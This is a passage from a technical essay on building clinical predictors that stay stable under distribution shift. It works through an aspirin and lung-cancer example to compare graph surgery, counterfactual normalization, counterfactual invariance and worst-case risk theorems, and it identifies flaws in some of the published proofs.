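| 2. Interventional | P(T \| Z, do(W)) | Deletes every arrow into W | Identifiability |
| 3. Counterfactual | Features take the values they would have had under a different cause | Deletes or replaces a single arrow | Identifiability and, usually, the form of the equations |

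Every stable conditional distribution equals an interventional one, and every stable interventional distribution equals a counterfactual one, so if no stable distribution exists at level 3, none exists at the lower levels. A complete search at level 3 would therefore determine whether a problem has any stable distribution, but Subbaswamy and colleagues leave finding such an algorithm as an open problem. The graph surgery algorithm is already a complete search for level 2.

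Deleting a single arrow is useful when the influence of only one of a variable's causes changes. A selection diagram marks the whole mechanism of aspirin use as mutable, even if most of it is the same across hospitals. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead mark individual arrows as unstable, and call a change in just one of them an *edge-strength shift*. By their standard, the ideal stable distribution removes only the unstable arrows.

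### An example that needs the third level

One of their graphs resembles the aspirin example with two changes. Suppose a national guideline now determines how much aspirin smokers receive, so the influence of smoking on aspirin is the same everywhere. Hospitals also give extra aspirin for the fever that lung cancer can cause, and the amount varies by hospital. This adds an unstable arrow T → A to the graph, while the association between aspirin and cancer through smoking is stable. The records also include the patient's age, which affects the risk of cancer.

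At level 1, the best stable predictor uses only age, because conditioning on aspirin or pain makes the prediction depend on the unstable arrow. At level 2, we can add pain and use aspirin to interpret it. The prediction is then proportional to P(T | age) · P(C | A, T). But do(A) deletes both influences on aspirin, including the stable one from smoking, so we can no longer use the dose as evidence that the patient smokes.

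At level 3, we can also use A(T=0), the dose the patient would have received without cancer. This deletes the arrow from cancer to the dose but keeps the influence of smoking. To see what the model would gain, suppose the guideline gives smokers one dose a day and non-smokers none. For fever, the source hospital gives each cancer patient one extra dose, and the target hospital gives two.

| Patient | Share of patients | Dose, source hospital | Dose, target hospital | Dose without cancer |
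|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, no cancer | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-smoker, cancer | 5% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Smoker, no cancer | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoker, cancer | 20% | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The relationship between the recorded dose and cancer differs between the hospitals. Among patients on one dose, 14% have cancer in the source hospital and none do in the target hospital. The dose a patient would have received without cancer separates smokers from non-smokers, so it corresponds to a risk of 40% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers in both hospitals. If we ignore age and pain, predicting from an intervention on the dose would give every patient the base rate of 25%.

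### Whether anyone can compute the feature

To find A(T=0) for a new patient, we must subtract the extra aspirin given because of cancer. If a patient in the source hospital is on one dose, the corrected dose is 1 without cancer and 0 with it. We therefore need to know whether the patient has cancer, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Guessing from the recorded dose would not help, because the right guess depends on the hospital's policy.

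Even with the diagnosis, we would need to know how much extra aspirin the new hospital gives, which is the quantity that varies between hospitals. It is hard to estimate even in the source hospital, because the records do not show who smokes. Cancer patients there take 1.4 more doses than others on average, but 0.4 of that difference is due to their smoking more often.

Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that level 3 distributions may not be identifiable and usually require assumptions about the equations, but they describe no way to obtain this feature when the target is unknown. Their learning algorithm replaces the unstable mechanism with a hypothetical one, reweights the source records to match, and fits a model to the features as recorded, without computing the counterfactual feature. Such a model works for new patients, but calculating the weights requires the effect of cancer on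 aspirin use to be identifiable, which it is not when smoking is hidden unless we make further assumptions.

In an earlier version of the hierarchy paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues give a corrected feature that does work at deployment. In their linear graph, the target has an unstable effect on X, and both the target and X affect Z. The corrected feature is Z* = Z − λX, where λ is the effect of X on Z. Anyone can compute it for a new case, because X is recorded and λ is the same everywhere. The corrected pain score has the same structure. Node-splitting cuts the stable arrow from aspirin to pain, and the changing prescribing policy is further upstream.

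So in practice we can delete an arrow if its cause is recorded by the time the model makes its prediction and we know the size of its effect in the new setting. We usually don't know that size when the deleted arrow is the one that shifts. If the target hospital used weaker tablets that relieved only one point of pain, adding three points to each aspirin taker's score would overstate their pain without aspirin by two points.

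Data from the target hospital could fix that correction. If aspirin use there were unrelated to cancer, the difference in average pain between patients with and without aspirin would equal the local effect, so the hospital could estimate the effect without knowing who has cancer. Otherwise, the hospital would need some records that include the diagnosis, or a trial of its own tablets.

The hierarchy therefore shows that interventions can discard stable information, but not that a usable predictor can recover it. When the corrected feature can be computed from an additive equation, as in the aspirin and Z* examples, graph surgery gives the same predictions.

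### Counterfactual invariance

Subtracting an effect makes sense for blood pressure or a pain score, but not for a paragraph of text. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) constrains the predictor instead of computing counterfactuals. It starts from a common test of language models. A tester changes a detail that should not matter, for example by replacing "Mexican food" with "Indian food" in a restaurant review, and checks whether the model's judgement of the review changes.

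Let N be the attribute that should not matter, and X(n) the features a case would have had if N had been n. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to N if

f(X(n)) = f(X(n′))

for all values n and n′, with probability 1. The condition applies to every individual case, so it is different from stability, which concerns whole populations.

The predictor based on corrected pain meets the condition for aspirin. If a patient started taking the drug, pain would fall by 3 points, but R = C + 3A and the prediction would stay the same. The graph surgery estimator in the yes-or-no example is stable but not counterfactually invariant. For a patient whose chest pain would disappear with aspirin, it gives a risk of 0.50 without the drug and 0.16 with it, although the patient's cancer status is the same in both cases.

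Requiring invariance there would leave only the constant prediction 0.25. For patients whose pain aspirin relieves, "pain without aspirin" and "no pain with aspirin" must lead to the same prediction. Some patients have pain either way, so pain must lead to the same prediction with and without the drug. Others never have pain, so the same holds for no pain. All four predictions must therefore be equal. Veitch and colleagues recognise the general problem that an invariant predictor ignores any part of the features that depends on both N and the target, even if that part is useful in every environment.

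### Different requirements for different causal directions

Nobody observes the same review written with two different values of N, so we cannot check the definition directly. But an invariant predictor depends only on the part of the features that N does not affect, and the causal graph implies that this part satisfies an independence condition with respect to N. We can use ordinary data to test whether a predictor satisfies the same condition. The condition depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features.

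| How the data arose | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | A film's star rating shapes the review; N is the genre | f(X) independent of N among cases with the same label |
| The features cause the label; a hidden common cause links N and the label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; N is its sentiment | f(X) independent of N overall |
| The features cause the label; selection of cases links N and the label | The same votes, but the dataset includes only certain reviews | f(X) independent of N among cases with the same label |

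The last row also assumes that the association between N and the label is *purely spurious*, meaning that the unaffected part of the features would be enough to predict the label if the association through selection did not exist.

The difference between the first two rows follows from the rules for open and blocked paths. Let V be the part of the features that N does not affect. When the label T causes the features, V and N are connected by the path V ← T ↔ N, which is open until we condition on T. When the features cause the label, the path is V → T ↔ N. Two arrows meet at T, so the path is blocked until we condition on it. A requirement that is correct for one structure is therefore generally wrong for the other.

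Corrected pain is a feature caused by the label. Among patients with cancer, R has the same distribution with and without aspirin. Across all patients in the source hospital, R averages 3.36 for aspirin takers and 2.64 for the others, because aspirin takers have cancer more often. Forcing the predictions to be independent of aspirin across all patients would remove some of the information about cancer.

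Veitch and colleagues enforce the requirement by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of N, either overall or within each label. The training data must record N or a substitute for it, but the trained model does not need N as an input. The method requires data from only one environment and does not require an equation for how N affects the text.

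They tested this by fine-tuning the language model BERT on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they attached meaningless tags to common words and made the tags correlate with the review score. Swapping the tags changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases when the penalty matched the causal structure, and in 2.8% with the best version of the other penalty. In another experiment, the label was the product category, which causes the text because it influences what people write. They swapped positive and negative adjectives in these reviews. The penalty for the wrong causal direction made predictions more sensitive to the swaps than weaker versions of the same penalty did.

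A predictor can meet the requirement without being invariant, because the requirement constrains the distribution of predictions across many cases, and individual predictions could still change with N in ways that cancel out. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a fundamental limit of observational data. Counterfactual normalization has a similar limit, because it closes the gap by assuming an equation that no data can fully confirm.

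They also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor in a new environment. The new environment may have a different distribution of the hidden common cause or a different selection rule, but the label must be equally common in both environments. If the features cause the label and a hidden common cause links the label to N, the proof also assumes that this association is purely spurious and that the features and the hidden cause affect the label additively. The guarantee can therefore fail if the base rate changes or the causes interact, which are the same two problems that undermine the corrected pain score.

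## How much accuracy stable predictors give up

A stable predictor leaves out associations that are real in the training hospital, so it usually predicts less accurately there than a model that uses them. For the yes-or-no aspirin example, we can calculate the loss in accuracy exactly. The table compares Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the predicted probability of cancer and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer). Lower scores are better.

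| Predictor | Source hospital | Target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, fitted in the source hospital | 0.143 | 0.159 |
| Graph surgery | 0.150 | 0.139 |
| Base rate | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Conditional, refitted in each hospital | 0.143 | 0.133 |

No predictor that uses only aspirin and chest pain can do better than the last row. The graph surgery estimator falls short of that limit by about 0.006 in each hospital. It keeps 85% of the conditional predictor's advantage over the base rate in the source hospital, and it clearly outperforms the conditional predictor in the target hospital.

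The graph surgery estimator applies the same rule in both hospitals, but its error differs because the mix of patients differs. Its average squared error is highest, at 0.43, for patients who have cancer and take aspirin. Aspirin hides the pain in half of this group, and the rule then gives those patients a risk of only 16%. The group makes up 17% of patients in the source hospital and 8% in the target hospital. The average squared error is 0.32 for cancer patients who don't take aspirin and less than 0.08 for patients without cancer.

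The reversed prescribing policy is an extreme case, and graph surgery becomes the more accurate method after a smaller change. Suppose a hospital gives aspirin to a share x of its smokers and 1 − x of its non-smokers. The source hospital has x = 0.8 and the target hospital has x = 0.2. The source-trained conditional predictor has the lower Brier score as long as x is above about 0.65. Graph surgery therefore has the lower score at a hospital that ignores smoking when prescribing, where x = 0.5.

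### A linear version

With continuous variables, we can write down the error for every possible policy. Let K be a smoking score with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

T = K + noise

A = wK + noise

C = T + bA + noise,

where each noise term is independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The target T is now a quantity, such as the size of a tumour relative to the average. The number w is the strength of smoking's influence on prescribing, which differs between hospitals, and b is the effect of aspirin on pain, which does not.

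A regression of C on T and A gives b, so we can work with the corrected pain score R = C − bA, which equals T plus noise. If we fit the conditional predictor in a hospital with w = 2, it comes out as (2A + 6R)/11. In a hospital with any other w, its error is

[(5 − 2w)K + 5 × (noise in T) − 2 × (noise in A) − 6 × (noise in C)] / 11,

and its mean squared error is therefore

((5 − 2w)² + 65) / 121.

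The stable predictor is 2R/3. Graph surgery and counterfactual normalization both produce it because the effects are additive. Its mean squared error is 2/3 for every w, since the relationship between R and T does not depend on w. Predicting the average for everyone has a mean squared error of 2.

| w | Conditional, fitted at w = 2 | Stable | Conditional, refitted at each w |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
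| −2 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The conditional predictor has lower error than the stable predictor for w between about 0.5 and 4.5. Outside that range its error is higher, by an amount that grows without limit, and below −4.2 or above 9.2 it does worse than predicting the average. In the training hospital, the stable predictor's error is 22% higher than the conditional predictor's. Some shifts reduce the conditional predictor's error, which is lowest at w = 2.5, where aspirin is slightly more informative than in training.

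In the hierarchy paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a stable predictor's error is constant whenever the variables are linearly related, normally distributed and centred on zero. The theorem doesn't cover the yes-or-no example. They also prove that the stable predictor matches the refitted one when the unstable arrow has strength zero, as in the row for w = 0.

Another of their results is that, with a single unstable arrow, the refitted predictor's error falls to zero as the arrow gets stronger, so a stable model would give up the most where the unstable association is strongest. This does not carry over to the aspirin graph. In their example, the arrow runs from the target to a feature, and a strong enough effect makes that feature an almost perfect measurement of the target. In the aspirin graph, the arrow starts at smoking, so however large w is, aspirin use reveals at most K,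 and the refitted predictor's error stays above 1/2. The stable predictor is therefore never more than 1/6 worse than the best local model.

### Simulations with linear models

Subbaswamy and Saria ran a simulation of this kind on their meningitis example, in which smoking is hidden and affects who takes beta blockers. They trained at w = 2 and tested in 100 environments with w evenly spaced between −3 and 7, drawing 30,000 samples in each. The error of the regression on all recorded features rose roughly as the square of the change in w, as in the formula above. Counterfactual normalization had a constant error, but it was higher than that regression's error near the training value. A regression that also included smoking had a constant error lower than that of counterfactual normalization.

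The graph surgery paper tested much larger shifts. Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin graph 500 times, each time drawing the strengths of the effects from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one scenario the prescribing policy changed, and they tested each fitted model at 100 values of w between −100 and 100, for 50,000 test environments in all. In another scenario the effect of smoking on cancer varied from −10 to 10, again with 50,000 test environments.

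Only graph surgery was stable throughout both scenarios. In the runs plotted in detail, ordinary regression did better close to the training environments, but its error grew quickly farther from them.

The outcome of such a comparison depends heavily on the range of test environments. In the closed-form model, the interval in which the conditional predictor is more accurate covers about 40% of the range from −3 to 7, but only 2% of the range from −100 to 100. Almost all the test environments in the first scenario were far outside the range of the training data. Pooling ten training environments doesn't make ordinary regression accurate at that distance, because ten random values of w rarely average exactly zero. The regression therefore keeps a small coefficient on aspirin, which causes a large error when w is 100.

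The feature-selection baseline was also weaker than it could have been. It used the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which compares training environments to find a stable set of features. In the first scenario only the empty set is stable, but the method chose all the features in 70% of runs, and so made the same predictions as ordinary regression. The ten training environments probably differed too little for its test to detect the instability. A modeller with the causal graph would have known to use the base rate.

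In the second scenario, no stable set of features exists. The method selected all the features in 60% of runs and none in most of the others. Using none was worse than ordinary regression because it discarded the information in aspirin use and chest pain. Using none was also not stable, because the target's spread changed with the effect of smoking, even though its average was zero in every environment.

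### Two simulated hospitals

Subbaswamy and Saria also simulated a diagnosis problem with a yes-or-no target. A hidden factor, present in half of the patients, raises the risk of disease from 10% to 70%. In the source hospital, 90% of patients with the factor and 10% of the others have a chronic condition. In the target hospital, the figures are 10% and 90%. The disease lowers blood pressure by 0.5 units, and the chronic condition lowers it by 0.3. A treatment raises blood pressure by an amount that starts at 2 and decays exponentially with time. The timing of the treatment depends on the chronic condition in the source hospital but not in the target hospital.

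They trained three logistic regressions on 1,600 source patients, then tested them on 400 other source patients and 1,000 target patients.

| Features | AUC, source hospital | AUC, target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, treatment time, chronic condition | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Corrected blood pressure only | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| All of the above | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Corrected blood pressure has the same distribution in both hospitals among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it. The averages of these two patient groups differ by 0.5, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.2, which implies an AUC of 0.96 in either hospital. The difference between 0.96 and 0.97 is therefore due to chance.

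The stable model beat the baseline even in the source hospital, where the unstable features were informative, probably because the baseline treats the effect of time since treatment as a straight line, whereas the correction uses the true exponential curve. The last row of the table gives a fairer idea of what unstable features contribute, because that model also has the corrected blood pressure. They raised the score by about 0.01 in the source hospital and lowered it by about 0.05 in the target hospital. Much of the baseline's fall from 0.95 to 0.80 seems to come from its poor model of the treatment.

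The correction was nearly perfect in this experiment because Subbaswamy and Saria fitted an equation of the right form. To see how much the results depend on this, they added random error to the true corrected values, raising its standard deviation from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and retrained the models. They repeated each step 50 times. In the source hospital, the model without unstable features was always less accurate than the one with them. In the target hospital, it was more accurate when the added errors were small and less accurate when they were large.

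We estimate from the design that corrected blood pressure alone does no better than the baseline in the target hospital once the added error has a standard deviation of about 0.37. Its AUC is 0.80 at that point and 0.64 at a standard deviation of 1. The disease changes blood pressure by only 0.5, so corrected blood pressure beats the baseline only if the standard deviation of the added error is less than about three-quarters of that effect.

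### Average error and worst-case error

A developer who expects to deploy a tool in many hospitals may care about its average error across them. In the hierarchy paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues represented the developer's uncertainty with a normal distribution over the strength of the unstable arrow, centred on its value in the source environment. They increased the standard deviation σ from 1 to 4 and sampled 1,000 environments at each step.

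They measured *regret*, a predictor's error minus that of the best predictor for the same environment. The predictor that used unstable features had the lower average regret for σ below 3.1, but its highest error was worse than the stable predictor's at every σ they tried. They also tested a compromise that starts from the stable features and adds unstable ones back as long as this lowers the expected error. For σ below 3.3, the compromise did as badly in the worst case as the unstable predictor. Subbaswamy and colleagues report a similar trade-off from partly simulated data in the 2022 journal version.

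The linear aspirin model leads to the same conclusion by calculation. If w varies between hospitals with mean 2 and standard deviation σ, the conditional predictor's average error is

(66 + 4σ²) / 121,

which is below 2/3 as long as σ is less than about 1.9. At that point the two predictors have the same average error, but the conditional one does worse in about a third of hospitals. It makes up for this with smaller errors in the rest.

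Both calculations assume that the training hospital is typical. If its policy were unusual, the distribution of w would be centred elsewhere, and the conditional predictor could be less accurate on average than the stable one even when hospitals differ little. A developer with data from one hospital cannot estimate either the centre or the spread.

### The cost of protecting against more changes

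So far only one mechanism has changed at a time. A cautious modeller might mark several as mutable, but this makes the stable predictor less accurate. The table shows the Brier scores in the source hospital for the yes-or-no example.

| What may change | Predictor | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Conditional | 0.143 |
| Prescribing | Graph surgery | 0.150 |
| Prescribing and the risk of cancer | Graph surgery with a flat prior | 0.184 |
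| Prescribing and aspirin's effect on pain | Base rate | 0.1875 |
| All three | None is stable | – |

The rule loses little accuracy when it is protected against a new prescribing policy. If it must also be protected against a changing risk of cancer, it loses most of its remaining advantage over the base rate, because it can no longer use the fact that most patients don't have cancer.

In the linear version, the stable predictor's error rises from 2/3 to 1 when the target is mutable. If only smoking's effect on T changes, the conditional predictor is still more accurate than the stable one while that effect is between about −0.7 and 2.3, compared with 1 in training. The stable predictor's error is also higher when the target has a weaker effect on symptoms. If the effect on pain were halved, the error would be 4, twice that of predicting the average in the training hospital.

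When aspirin's effect on chest pain may change, S also points to chest pain. Graph surgery then intervenes on chest pain, which deletes the arrows into it from both aspirin and cancer. Chest pain then no longer helps predict cancer, even though cancer causes as much pain as before.

A modeller who knows that only the drug's effect varies can do better than this. The variation does not affect patients who take no aspirin, so the modeller can keep the graph surgery predictions for them and predict the base rate of 0.25 for aspirin takers. This rule is stable and has a Brier score of 0.174 in the source hospital. The graph surgery algorithm does not find it, because a selection diagram cannot show that a mechanism changes for only some patients.

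An extra arrow from S can remove most of a stable predictor's advantage over the base rate, so it is worth checking whether the mechanism really varies before adding the arrow.

### When the conditional predictor is the better choice

The conditional predictor is more accurate than a stable one if the mechanisms it relies on change little. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) makes this point for data that omit some causes of the target. Stable models then discard informative features, and they often do worse than ordinary regression if the discarded associations still hold in the new environment. On real tabular data, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that models using all the features beat models using only the causal features, both in the training domain and outside it.

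The conditional predictor can also be better when large changes are possible but rare. In the aspirin example, if every patient came from a hospital like either the source or the target, the conditional predictor would have the lower average Brier score as long as more than about 76% of patients came from hospitals like the source.

This calculation weights all errors equally. In the target hospital, more than half of the conditional predictor's excess error falls on patients who have chest pain and take no aspirin, who make up a quarter of all patients. It estimates their risk at 36%, but the true risk is 61%. If the predictor decides who gets a scan, it is most likely to miss cancers in these patients, and good average accuracy elsewhere does not help them. Subbaswamy and colleagues focus on shifts of unlimited size for this kind of reason. They are concerned with safety-critical uses,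 where failures do serious harm, and they consider it difficult to set accurate limits on a shift in advance, as methods for shifts of limited size require.

A hospital that can diagnose enough of its own patients can also refit the conditional predictor locally. In the yes-or-no example, this means estimating four frequencies. With n diagnosed patients in the target hospital, estimation error adds about 0.64/n to the Brier score, so a little over 100 patients are enough to match graph surgery. Refitting a tool with dozens of features would take far more patients.

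## Whether the stable predictor has the lowest worst-case error

A developer who cannot know which hospitals will use a tool may want to minimize its highest possible error. A predictor's *worst-case risk* is its highest expected error over all the environments that the selection diagram allows. A stable predictor can still have a high worst-case risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues claim that graph surgery is always the optimal stable predictor, and that it has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors if either of two conditions holds.

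### Two conditions and the proof they share

The first claim concerns squared error and the version of the estimator that sets the mutable variables M from outside and conditions on all the other features. Theorem 3 applies if this interventional distribution is identifiable and equals an ordinary conditional distribution P(T | Z) for some set of features Z. The mouse experiment is an example, because its prediction reduces to P(X2 | X1). Theorem 4 applies if the distribution is identifiable and does not depend on the values we set M to. Subbaswamy and colleagues' example of this case is the front-door graph, where the formula averages over all doses.

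Both proofs adapt the one that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used for stable feature sets. For any allowed environment Q, they construct a second environment P in which each mutable variable is drawn independently from its overall distribution in Q. The selection diagram allows P because mutable mechanisms may change in any way. In P, observing a mutable variable reveals nothing about its causes, so it affects the prediction in the same way as setting the variable. Therefore, no predictor has lower error in P than the surgery estimator.

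To finish the proof, we need surgery's error in Q to be no higher than its error in P. If that holds for every Q, no other predictor can have a lower worst-case error.

To prove Theorem 3, Subbaswamy and colleagues argue that the features in Z and the target have the same joint distribution in P and Q. This is not always true. If doctors choose a drug's dose by the patient's age and the predictor uses both age and dose, environment P removes the link between them. The conclusion still holds in that example if age and dose are the only causes that matter, because the estimator is then the best predictor in every hospital. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, avoid this problem in graphs without hidden common causes. They randomise only the mutable variables that are direct effects of the target, which leaves the features the predictor uses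 unchanged.

### The front-door graph is a counterexample to Theorem 4

The last step of the proof fails for Theorem 4, and we can check this with the front-door numbers used earlier. Half of the patients are severely ill. 80% of patients on the high dose have a high blood level, compared with 20% of those on the low dose. At either dose, graph surgery predicts a 65% chance of recovery for patients with a high blood level and 35% for those with a low one.

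In a hospital that ignores severity when it chooses doses, these predictions have an average squared error of 0.2275. In a hospital that gives the high dose to all severely ill patients and the low dose to everyone else, most patients with a high blood level are severely ill, and only 50% of them recover. The error of graph surgery rises to 0.2725 there.

The following rule, which also uses the dose, does better in the worst case.

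| Predicted chance of recovery | High blood level | Low blood level |
|---|---|---|
| High dose | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Low dose | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Its average squared error is 0.2356 for both severely and mildly ill patients, whichever dose they receive, so no dosing policy can change it. Graph surgery therefore does not have the lowest worst-case risk here, although the example meets the condition of Theorem 4. The theorem assumes continuous variables, but adding a little continuous noise to each variable would barely change these figures.

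The published proof treats surgery's errors in P and Q as equal because the prediction does not depend on the dose. But the error also depends on how often patients with a given blood level recover, which varies with the policy.

### A condition under which the argument works

The proof is valid when surgery's error is the same in every environment, because the last step requires only that the error be no higher in Q than in P.

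The linear version of the aspirin example meets this condition. The stable predictor's error there is 2/3 however strongly smoking influences prescribing, even if that influence is non-linear. No predictor can have an error below 2/3 in a hospital that prescribes at random, so none has a lower worst-case error. The same reasoning applies to any version of this graph in which the effects on pain are additive, and to a front-door graph in which recovery is a score made up of a blood-level effect, a severity effect and independent noise.

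Additivity therefore makes counterfactual normalization possible and, in these graphs, also ensures that the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case error.

### The worst case in the yes-or-no aspirin example

The yes-or-no version is not additive and meets neither of Subbaswamy and colleagues' conditions. The surgery prediction depends on whether the patient takes aspirin and differs from the base rate, which is the only stable conditional distribution.

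We can calculate the worst case directly. For a fixed predictor, let r(k, a) be the average squared error among patients with smoking status k and aspirin use a. The policy does not affect r(k, a), and the risk is

risk = Σₖ P(k) · Σₐ P(a | k) · r(k, a).

The risk is linear in the prescribing probabilities P(a | k), so for each smoking group it is highest if the hospital gives aspirin to everyone or to no one. That leaves four policies to check.

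For graph surgery, r is 0.207 for smokers on aspirin and 0.172 for smokers not on it. For non-smokers, it is 0.098 with aspirin and 0.100 without. The worst policy gives aspirin only to smokers, which makes the risk (0.207 + 0.100) / 2 ≈ 0.154. The table shows the results for all four policies.

| Who gets aspirin | Graph surgery | Conditional, fitted in the source hospital | Surgery with a flat prior | Base rate |
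|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.136 | 0.145 | 0.168 | **0.1875** |
| Everybody | 0.152 | 0.158 | **0.193** | **0.1875** |
| Smokers only | **0.154** | 0.138 | 0.187 | **0.1875** |
| Non-smokers only | 0.135 | **0.164** | 0.174 | **0.1875** |

Graph surgery has the lowest worst-case risk of these four rules, but not of all possible rules. Suppose we lower its predictions for patients who do not take aspirin, from 0.50 to 0.43 if they have chest pain and from 0.05 to 0.03 if they do not. The highest risk of this adjusted rule is 0.152, in the hospital that gives aspirin to everybody. No rule can have a lower worst-case risk, because 0.152 is the lowest risk any predictor can achieve in that hospital.

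The adjustment helps because, under the policy that is worst for graph surgery, only non-smokers go without aspirin, and they have cancer less often than the average patient. But the adjustment lowers the worst-case risk by only about 0.0014, so graph surgery is nearly optimal in the example that introduces it.

### What "optimal" means in Theorem 5

Theorem 5 states that the surgery estimator is optimal among the stable distributions, conditional or interventional, that a developer can use to predict the target. Its proof relies on the fact that the algorithm's candidates include every such distribution.

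The algorithm chooses from this list by validation loss in the source environment, so the theorem means only that no stable candidate is more accurate than the chosen one in the hospital that supplied the data. It does not compare the candidates' errors in other hospitals.

Candidates can rank differently by source-hospital risk and by worst-case risk. The flat-prior rule has a lower Brier score than the base rate in the source hospital (0.184 against 0.1875) but a higher worst-case risk (0.193 against 0.1875). This does not affect the algorithm's choice in the aspirin example, because a third candidate beats both rules on each measure. Without that candidate, the algorithm would return the flat-prior rule, despite its higher worst-case risk.

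### Liu and colleagues' objection

Liu and colleagues mainly study this choice among stable predictors. For graphs in which the target's mechanism is fixed and there are no hidden common causes, they compare the candidates P(T | Z, do(M)), where Z is any subset of the features that are not mutable. The full set might seem safest because it contains the most stable information.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives a graphical condition under which this is right. If the target has no arrow to any non-mutable variable downstream of its mutable direct effects, the full set has the lowest worst-case risk of all the subsets.

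Suppose hospitals give aspirin for the fever that lung cancer can cause, and smoking plays no role. The graph is T → A → C ← T, where T is cancer, A is aspirin (the mutable variable) and C is chest pain. The condition fails because chest pain is downstream of aspirin and cancer also causes it directly. If cancer did not directly cause pain, the condition would hold. Pain would then carry no information about cancer once aspirin was set from outside, so the prediction would be the base rate of cancer.

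Their Proposition 4.2 shows that, in general, the condition holds exactly when the do-operator can be removed, so that the interventional distribution reduces to a conditional one. In graphs without hidden common causes, the known guarantee for the full set therefore covers only problems that a developer could have solved by choosing features.

When the condition fails, the full set can be worse than the empty one. Liu and colleagues show this with a binary example on the same graph, in which one person in 1,000 has a disease. A mutable switch determines how well a test works. With the switch on, the test is positive for 99.9% of people with the disease and 0.1% of people without it. With the switch off, it is positive half the time, whether or not the person has the disease.

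The stable predictor that uses the test gives a risk of 0.5 after a positive result with the switch on, and almost zero after a negative one. With the switch off, it gives the base rate of 0.001. In the worst environment, the switch is on for healthy people and off for the sick. The test then never helps to find a sick person, but it produces false alarms among the healthy. The squared error is

0.001 × 0.998 + 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25 ≈ 0.00125,

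while predicting the base rate for everyone has an error of about 0.00100 in every environment. (The paper's appendix ends this calculation with the inequality 994 > −1, which cannot be right because the left-hand side is an average of squared probabilities. The example still supports the claim.)

The example proves that using all the stable information is not always safest, but it does not show that discarding information is usually wise. With the aspirin numbers on this graph, the worst policy gives aspirin to exactly those patients who have cancer, and even then graph surgery's risk is 0.164, below the 0.1875 from predicting the base rate.

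### Estimating the worst case and searching faster

Liu and colleagues propose estimating each predictor's worst-case risk and choosing the predictor with the lowest. Their Theorem 4.8 shows that we need only consider environments in which each mutable variable is a deterministic function of its direct causes. This generalises the four-policy calculation above. They represent the function with a neural network and train it to maximise the predictor's error.

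This requires data on the direct causes of the mutable variables. In the original aspirin graph, the worst policy depends on smoking, which nobody recorded, so the method cannot search over policies that depend on it.

With 25 stable features there are about 33.5 million subsets, too many to train a neural network for each, but many lead to the same predictor. Two subsets are equivalent if they share features that make all their other features irrelevant to the target. Liu and colleagues describe a recursive algorithm that finds groups of equivalent subsets from the graph, so only one subset from each group needs testing. On their Alzheimer's data, the algorithm found 25,307 groups, and the search took 42 hours instead of an estimated 6.4 years. The number of groups grows polynomially when the graph consists mostly of a few long chains, but can grow much faster in dense graphs.

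They also simulated data from 20 environments, using ten for training and ten for testing. When the graphical condition held, their method and graph surgery had the same highest error, 0.926. When it failed, their method's highest error was 1.079 and graph surgery's was 1.101, a difference of only 2%. In this second setting, the subsets that did better on validation data tended to have higher worst-case errors. Source accuracy was therefore misleading as a way to choose a subset, although relying on it raised the worst-case error only slightly in this case.

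### The stable blanket

Kühne and colleagues approach the worst-case question through a game in which a developer publishes a predictor and someone then changes some of its inputs in response. For example, a car insurer might predict claims from a car's safety features and colour. Adding safety features lowers both the premium and the true risk, but choosing another colour may lower only the premium. In such settings the environment depends on the predictor, so a guarantee against every allowed change is more relevant than it is for hospitals that choose their policies for reasons unrelated to the predictor.

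Their preferred feature set, the *stable blanket*, consists of the target's direct causes, those direct effects that are neither mutable nor downstream of a mutable effect, and the other direct causes of these effects. It contains the same information about the target as the larger stable set that Kostin and colleagues describe, without the irrelevant features. Kühne and colleagues prove that predicting from the stable blanket gives the lowest error in every environment among predictors that use neither the mutable effects nor anything downstream of them.

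Whether any predictor at all has a lower worst-case risk is a harder question, and they give two conditions under which none does.

- For every allowed environment, there is another in which the stable blanket has the same distribution but the excluded features add no information about the target.
- The graph meets the same condition as in Liu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, and the allowed environments include ones that replace the target's mutable effects with independent noise.

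This goes further than Liu and colleagues' theorem, which compares only stable predictors with one another. It also improves on the result of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, because the set of possible environments does not depend on which features the developer chose.

Kühne and colleagues show by example that the graphical condition cannot be dropped. The target T is a fair coin toss, and the graph is T → M → X ← T. If the mutable variable M is 0, X equals T. If M is 1, X differs from T with probability p, where p is below one half. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always gives 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. The graph surgery estimator uses both X and M, and its squared error is at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p = 0.1.

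A second example on the same graph favours the stable blanket. The target is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When M is 0, X is a coin toss and graph surgery predicts 0. When M is 1, X shows whether the target is at least 0, and graph surgery predicts 0.5 if X is 1 and −1 if X is 0.

| Environment | Graph surgery | Stable blanket (always predicts 0) |
|---|---|---|
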